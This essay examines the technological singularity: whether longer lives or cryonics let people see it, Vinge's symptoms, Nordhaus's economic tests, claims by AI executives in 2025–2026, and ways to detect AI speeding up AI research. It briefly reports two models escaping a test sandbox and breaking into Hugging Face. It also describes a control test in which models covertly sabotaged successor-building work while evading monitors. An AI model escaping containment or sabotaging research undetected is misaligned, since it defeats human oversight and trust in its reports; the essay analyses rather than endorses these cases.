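Kurzweil and others who expect a sudden change usually expect AI to bring it about. This creates a problem for anyone who hopes to live long enough to see a late singularity. Life-extending medicine helps a person see it only if the medicine arrives before she dies and the singularity arrives after she would otherwise have died. If only superhuman AI can develop the medicine, it can't help anyone live to the trigger date, because anyone who receives it will already have seen superhuman AI.

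In that case, no one alive in 2026 would live to see a singularity in 2600, no matter how good medicine became afterward. Such medicine could still help people live to the end of a long transition. If the trigger came in 2045 and the transition took a century, today's 30-year-olds would need that medicine to see it completed.

Kurzweil forecasts longevity escape velocity three years after machines outdo people in most fields and 13 years before the singularity. By his definition of the singularity, longer lives would therefore let people survive those 13 years and see it. But by Vinge's definition, escape velocity would result from the singularity rather than help people live to see it.

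AI might also transform medicine without being superhuman in general, for example if it were excellent at designing drugs but poor at designing better AI. Escape velocity could then come long before any singularity. Naam's argument about diminishing returns is consistent with this, since AI could match human researchers and greatly speed up biology without ever setting off an intelligence explosion. But the later the singularity comes, the longer people would have to live to see it, and it would often be late because AI in general had stalled, in which case AI would also do less for medicine.

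De Grey's original plan avoids this circularity because it relied on human researchers repairing damage one type at a time. Futurismic's *Aubrey de Grey on the Singularity* quotes him as saying that a singularity of the event-horizon kind would require fully autonomous machines that improve themselves, and that he wasn't convinced such machines were possible in the strong sense required. If his medical plan works and such machines prove possible after all, people born this century could live to see a singularity many centuries away. For that to happen, human researchers would have to make death rates fall about five times as fast as they have recently, and sustain that pace.

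### Waiting in the freezer

The remaining possibility for people who die too early is cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain at very low temperatures after death in the hope that someone can one day repair and revive it. Kurzweil plans to stay alive until escape velocity, but he told an interviewer that "cryogenic freezing is the fallback", according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. He also intends to make a digital replica of himself, though this would let him see the singularity only if the replica were him and not a copy.

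Cryonics avoids the circle because the medicine doesn't have to come before the patient dies. If superhuman AI is needed to revive people, they can in principle stay frozen until it exists. Cold enough storage almost stops chemical change, so 500 years might do little more damage to the body than 50, but the organisation storing it is less likely to last that long. If storage has a 1% chance of failing each year, through bankruptcy, war or neglect, 37% of patients would still be frozen in 2126 but only 0.3% in 2600. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% raises those figures to 90% and 56%.

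The freezing would also have to preserve whatever makes somebody the same person, and the people or machines of the future would have to want to revive them. Nobody has revived a frozen human, so there is no success rate to use in the calculation. Even a revived patient would have missed the singularity itself and would see only the world it had produced.

### A longer life and the word "near"

People often use "near" to mean "in my lifetime". In that sense, longer lives could make a distant singularity near without changing its date. Prinz's reading of Chalmers, that nobody now alive would see superintelligence, assumes ordinary lifespans. If people reached longevity escape velocity in 2050, with remaining life expectancy growing by more than a year each year, many children born in 2026 might live to see superintelligence in 2300, and Chalmers's argument wouldn't need to change.

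Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity* quotes the futurist Michael Anissimov, who thought it very plausible that people would live to 200 or 300 and expected to do so himself. He said this had "very little, if anything, to do with the Singularity". If machines surpass us in 2600, longer lives could mean that people born in 2026 are there to see it, but the event will be the same as if everyone watching had been born in 2570.

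## How anyone could tell that it has begun

Since 2025, several heads of AI companies have said that the singularity has already started. Depending on how the singularity is defined, an observer could check this by looking for an economy growing faster than ever before, machines that beat people at nearly every task, AI that keeps shortening the time needed to build better AI, or forecasts that no longer work.

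### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge expected signs of the Singularity well before it arrived. In his 1993 essay he predicted that automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. He thought radical ideas would become commonplace ever more quickly, and that other artists would run into the same difficulty as science-fiction writers. Comic-book writers had already told him they worried about how to create spectacular effects once everyday technology could show anything. He also expected the idea of the Singularity to spread until it was commonplace.

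That last prediction has come true. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Zahn (2026) quotes Altman as saying that he and his colleagues used to discuss the singularity at lunch "in a very not-serious way". In *Import AI 482*, an autumn 2026 issue of his AI newsletter, Jack Clark lists "the singularity which has already begun" among the inspirations for a short story, without defending the phrase.

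The evidence on jobs is mixed. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, says that AI systems now write software better and more efficiently than the vast majority of engineers, and Zahn reports thousands of recent job cuts attributed to AI. Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises claims about AI, points out that some employers boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he calls this the "Klarna Effect".

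Even if all the symptoms were easy to see, they would be weak evidence, because most of them would also appear in a world where superhuman minds never arrive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a singularity within twenty years. She expects automation of high-level jobs with 90% probability if a singularity is coming and 60% if it isn't. Seeing that automation should raise her estimate from 20% to only 27%.

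Vinge's thoughts about what we'd see if the Singularity were not coming are more useful. In that case, he expected computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work that further progress required. Such a halt could have counted against him, but hardware kept improving, and AI now does some of the engineering. Clark describes a Chinese test, AscendGYM, that measures how well AI models speed up the low-level programs running on Huawei's AI chips.

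All these are symptoms that the singularity is approaching. Vinge thought its arrival would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and might surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. The Post-Human era might follow within a month or two, or even a day or two. If the singularity had begun this way in January 2026, people would hardly still have been arguing in the autumn about whether it had begun.

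But Vinge also thought that people and machines were already gradually merging, mostly without the developers recognising this for what it was. If a singularity came this way, people could well argue for years about whether it had started.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed tests that rely on official statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he set the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year, at which output doubles in less than four years.

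Nordhaus argued that cheaper computing needn't lead to growth like that, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. "Consumers may love their iPhones, but they cannot eat the electronic output," he wrote. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when their relative cost changes. If it is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly take up more and more of the cost, and they hold growth back. If it is above 1, producers shift towards information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. In his model,

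growth of output = α × (growth in quality of capital + growth in quantity of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is roughly capital's share of national income. Suppose capital improves by 10% a year and its quantity grows by 5%, while labour stays constant. With α at 0.4, output grows by 6% a year. With α close to 1, it grows by nearly 15%. People then invest part of the extra output in more capital, so growth rises further. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

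He derived six tests from this model and applied them to the United States.

| What a coming Singularity requires | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | About 1, too close to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, threshold in about 2100 |
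| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It did, though the share of computers themselves had recently fallen | Positive, threshold over 100 years away |
| Productivity growth that the statistics miss shows up in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

He also found that, across 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of people's budgets. This slowed the growth of consumption, though only by about 0.1% a year.

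The dates in the table are much less reliable than the results beside them. Nordhaus extended the rise in capital's share in a straight line, from about 40% to 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% in his simulation. But his model implies that the economy would accelerate if a Singularity were coming. If the yearly rise in capital's share itself grew by 5% a year, the share would reach 80% in about 2050 instead of 2100.

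Nordhaus's first version (2015) had also concluded that the Singularity was not near. The article appeared in an economics journal in 2021. The data in the 2017 version end in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, so its results can't settle a claim about 2026. But anyone can repeat the tests with newer figures, and Nordhaus hoped people would use them to track whether the Singularity was approaching.

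Nordhaus's threshold of 20% annual growth is also far above what some people now mean by an economic singularity. In a lecture in October 2026, Clark said that under "singularity-esque conditions" American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030. If it was roughly $32 trillion in 2026, that is growth of about 8% a year. This would be extraordinary for a rich country, but growth of 20% a year would bring output to $66 trillion.

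A negative result wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion either. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* notes that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies must first reorganise their work and governments must build expertise. The economy might therefore be one of the last places to show signs of the explosion.

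### What the claimants mean

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, Altman wrote: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought the most significant thing about advanced AI was perhaps that researchers could use it to speed up AI research. He admitted this was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code unaided, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) took his "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. If so, Altman borrowed the phrase from Vinge's school but used it for self-improving technology.

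On 25 July 2026, Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Journalists explained Altman's remark in three ways. Zahn wrote that, according to Altman, AI had reached the threshold at which it can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described the threshold as AI that surpasses humans. The Week described it as the point where people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. The remark could be true on one reading and false on the others. Marcus complained that none of the executives making such claims had defined what they meant.

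Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has been saying since January 2026 that we are in the singularity. In the summer he gave a reason, which Axios quotes: "AI is already superhuman at many things." That is a much lower standard than surpassing the best humans at nearly everything. Computers were already superhuman at arithmetic and at searching long lists when Vinge wrote his essay in 1993.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, made a more cautious claim at a company conference in May 2026. He said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". News reports list him alongside Altman and Musk, but his remark implies that the singularity is near but not yet reached, and he didn't say how near.

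Clark made the fullest case in "Inside the Event Horizon", a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He defined the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so drastically that people struggle to keep up, and said there was now convincing evidence that it had begun.

| Who | Claim | Definition it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | "Past the event horizon" | Self-improving technology, at an early stage |
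| Altman, July 2026 | "In the singularity" | Unclear |
| Musk, 2026 | "In the Singularity" | Superhuman intelligence, but only at "many things" |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | In the "foothills" | Unclear, and still ahead |
| Clark, October 2026 | It "has now begun" | Accelerating change, especially in science |

All four men lead or helped found companies that build AI, so they have an interest in making it sound momentous. Clark at least raised the point himself, writing that he was both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it.

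His evidence is mainly about what AI can do. He mentioned proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems and viruses that researchers had designed with AI. He also cited Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields, on which the best score rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7% in October 2026. These results are impressive, but his definition is about the pace of science as a whole, and he told his audience to expect that to speed up "in the coming years". He showed that the cause of the acceleration may now exist, but the acceleration was still a forecast.

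### Frozen models and missing ladders

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, answered Altman within a week. In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they argue that a singularity needs machines that repeatedly improve themselves and machines that exceed human intelligence. They think today's AI does neither.

On self-improvement, they point out that a language model can't learn while it runs. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called weights, which stay fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw a similar limit. He told Business Insider that AI was showing the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but that using it was like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

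This would refute the claim that the Hugging Face model was making itself smarter during the break-in, but not the idea of an intelligence explosion. In Good's argument, a machine can design a better successor, and a series of frozen models could do that if each one did the work of building the next. Riemer and Peter's better point is that people still start and direct every training run. They accept that models help by generating training data and writing code, so the disagreement is about how much of the work the models do.

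Riemer and Peter argue that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are both climbing. AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. But superhuman intelligence usually means outperforming the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, which doesn't require a single scale.

By that standard, the singularity had not arrived in October 2026. Clark reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Suvrat Raju, a physicist who commented on the results, knew of nobody who could solve any significant fraction of them without AI. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of what people can infer from pictures and videos, the model scored 53.6% and people 93.1%. One sample question is whether more books would fit in a pictured bookcase. This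 gap could close quickly, as others have, but Musk's "many things" was more accurate than "nearly everything" would have been.

Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group set a higher standard, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve losing control of an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. In the Hugging Face case, the models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Keeping control matters a great deal for safety, but none of Sandberg's nine definitions requires losing it. An obedient machine could still set off an intelligence explosion, as Good hoped one would.

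### Is AI speeding up AI research?

To detect an intelligence explosion, an observer would have to show that AI is shortening the time needed to build better AI, and that each improvement shortens it further. Measuring how much work AI does isn't enough to show this.

Clark says that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. If writing code used to take 40% of the time in a research project and now goes ten times as fast, the project takes 64% of its old time, so research runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would run only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. Axios reports that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers, so this remaining work may well limit the speed of research.

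Some newer tests try to measure this remaining work. TasteVal, a test by P-Zero Research that Clark describes, measures "research taste". An AI model receives a research problem, designs a series of experiments and draws conclusions from them. The company compared the models with 24 experts on eight tasks. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat the experts by a factor of 2.3, measured in equivalent computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The company estimates that this skill has doubled every three months since December 2025. But the margin of error for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so growth over a year could be anywhere from fivefold to about 130-fold. The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving.

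A human researcher still did better than the best AI system on FrontierML, which tests whole projects. In each task, an AI agent gets a small budget to build a working machine-learning system. Across 21 tasks, the human improved the score by an average of 56 points with $10 and 66.1 with $200. Opus 5.5, the best AI system, improved it by 45.4 and 58.8.

In autumn 2026, AI was ahead of experts at some parts of AI research and slightly behind on complete projects. People at the companies involved don't claim that AI can already improve itself without human help. Mirendil, a startup that used AI for much of the work of training its own models, wrote that it hadn't reached "fully autonomous recursive self-improvement yet". Clark thought this was more likely to become possible in 2027. He could still tell the IMF that the singularity had begun because his definition doesn't require AI to improve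 itself autonomously.

Even a real speed-up could be a one-time gain. Suppose a new generation of AI used to take 12 months to develop, and help from AI cuts this to eight. If the gain happens only once, the next generation also takes eight months. If there is a feedback loop, it might take just over five. The two cases look identical until the second generation appears, more than 13 months after the AI began to help, and even then one early release might be luck. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of a recent speed-up at Anthropic is therefore compatible with both cases. Showing that an explosion was under way would take several generations, each arriving faster than the last.

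The companies would also need records they could trust. In a test called RSI Control Arena, Scale AI told six leading models to do a normal part of building their successor while secretly carrying out a harmful second task, such as overlooking planted errors. According to Clark, the models succeeded at the second task in 180 of 374 runs, and some of their sabotage looked no more suspicious to the monitors than honest work. The models were following instructions, so this doesn't show that they would sabotage research without being told to. But as AI does more of the research, people will increasingly rely on AI for reports on how it is going.

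### Can anyone know that the horizon is behind us?

Bostrom compared entering the singularity to crossing a black hole's event horizon without noticing. The comparison fits Altman's remark that the world in 2025 was less weird than one would expect so close to superintelligence. It also means that an ordinary-looking world is not evidence for or against the singularity having begun.

If nobody can notice the crossing, Altman couldn't have observed that we were past it. He could only have inferred it from a theory of what conditions make the outcome unavoidable.

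In June 2025, Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon". He gave a partial argument for this, that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" because the scientific insights behind existing models would take us very far. That may be true, but it is a forecast about research, which could still stall. His claim might therefore have been true at the time, but he couldn't have known it.

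People also use the phrase to mean different things. For Nordhaus, the event horizon is the point where computer intelligence leaves no room for humans to intervene. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, found no evidence that "we have passed a point of no return". Marcus argued that we can still switch the machines off "if we want to" and that greed is the main reason we don't.

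If Marcus is right, there may be no horizon. People who could stop developing AI but never choose to would reach the same outcome as people who could not stop, but only the second group would be inside a horizon. Clark's lecture is open to the same objection because, despite its title, he called for restraint and for rules to "pace or otherwise control" the development of AI. People inside a horizon could still try to prepare for what is coming, but it would be too late to decide against it.

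### If it is slow and predictable

Altman wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit", and that progress always looks vertical ahead of us and flat behind us, although "it's one smooth curve". That curve, like the one on which Kurzweil looked for a knee, can't show that the singularity began in 2025 rather than 1995.

A gradual change can still fit the event-horizon definition, because machine intelligence might grow smoothly while its effects became impossible to foresee. Similarly, someone can heat a pan of water steadily and still be unable to say where the first bubble will form.

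If the singularity is a point beyond which prediction fails completely, people who can still forecast developments haven't passed it. Altman declared that the event horizon was behind us, but in the same post he predicted that 2026 would likely bring AI systems that could figure out new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. He added that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. If the mathematical results that Clark lists hold up, the forecast for 2026 was right. One correct forecast is weak evidence that developments are still predictable, especially when it came from someone whose company was building the systems.

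One possible test is to score forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If careful forecasters could no longer beat 0.25 on broad questions about the world two years ahead, such as whether most adults would still have jobs, prediction at that distance would have failed. But ordinary acceleration could also cause this by bringing the moving horizon closer.

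If people couldn't understand events even afterwards, that would be a stronger sign. This didn't happen with the physics test. Its makers first thought Astra had scored in the high eighties, but Astra's responses described several of the official answers as wrong, and when the experts rechecked their calculations they found subtle errors. They hadn't foreseen the corrections, but they could follow them once they saw them.

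Clark suspects that people may spend tens or hundreds of times as long understanding the year's machine-written mathematics as the machines spent producing it. Researchers could track that ratio, and a rise would show that human understanding was falling behind, which is all that Vinge's milder 1998 wording requires. His opaque wall would require stronger evidence, such as a computer-verified proof that mathematicians still couldn't understand after decades of trying.
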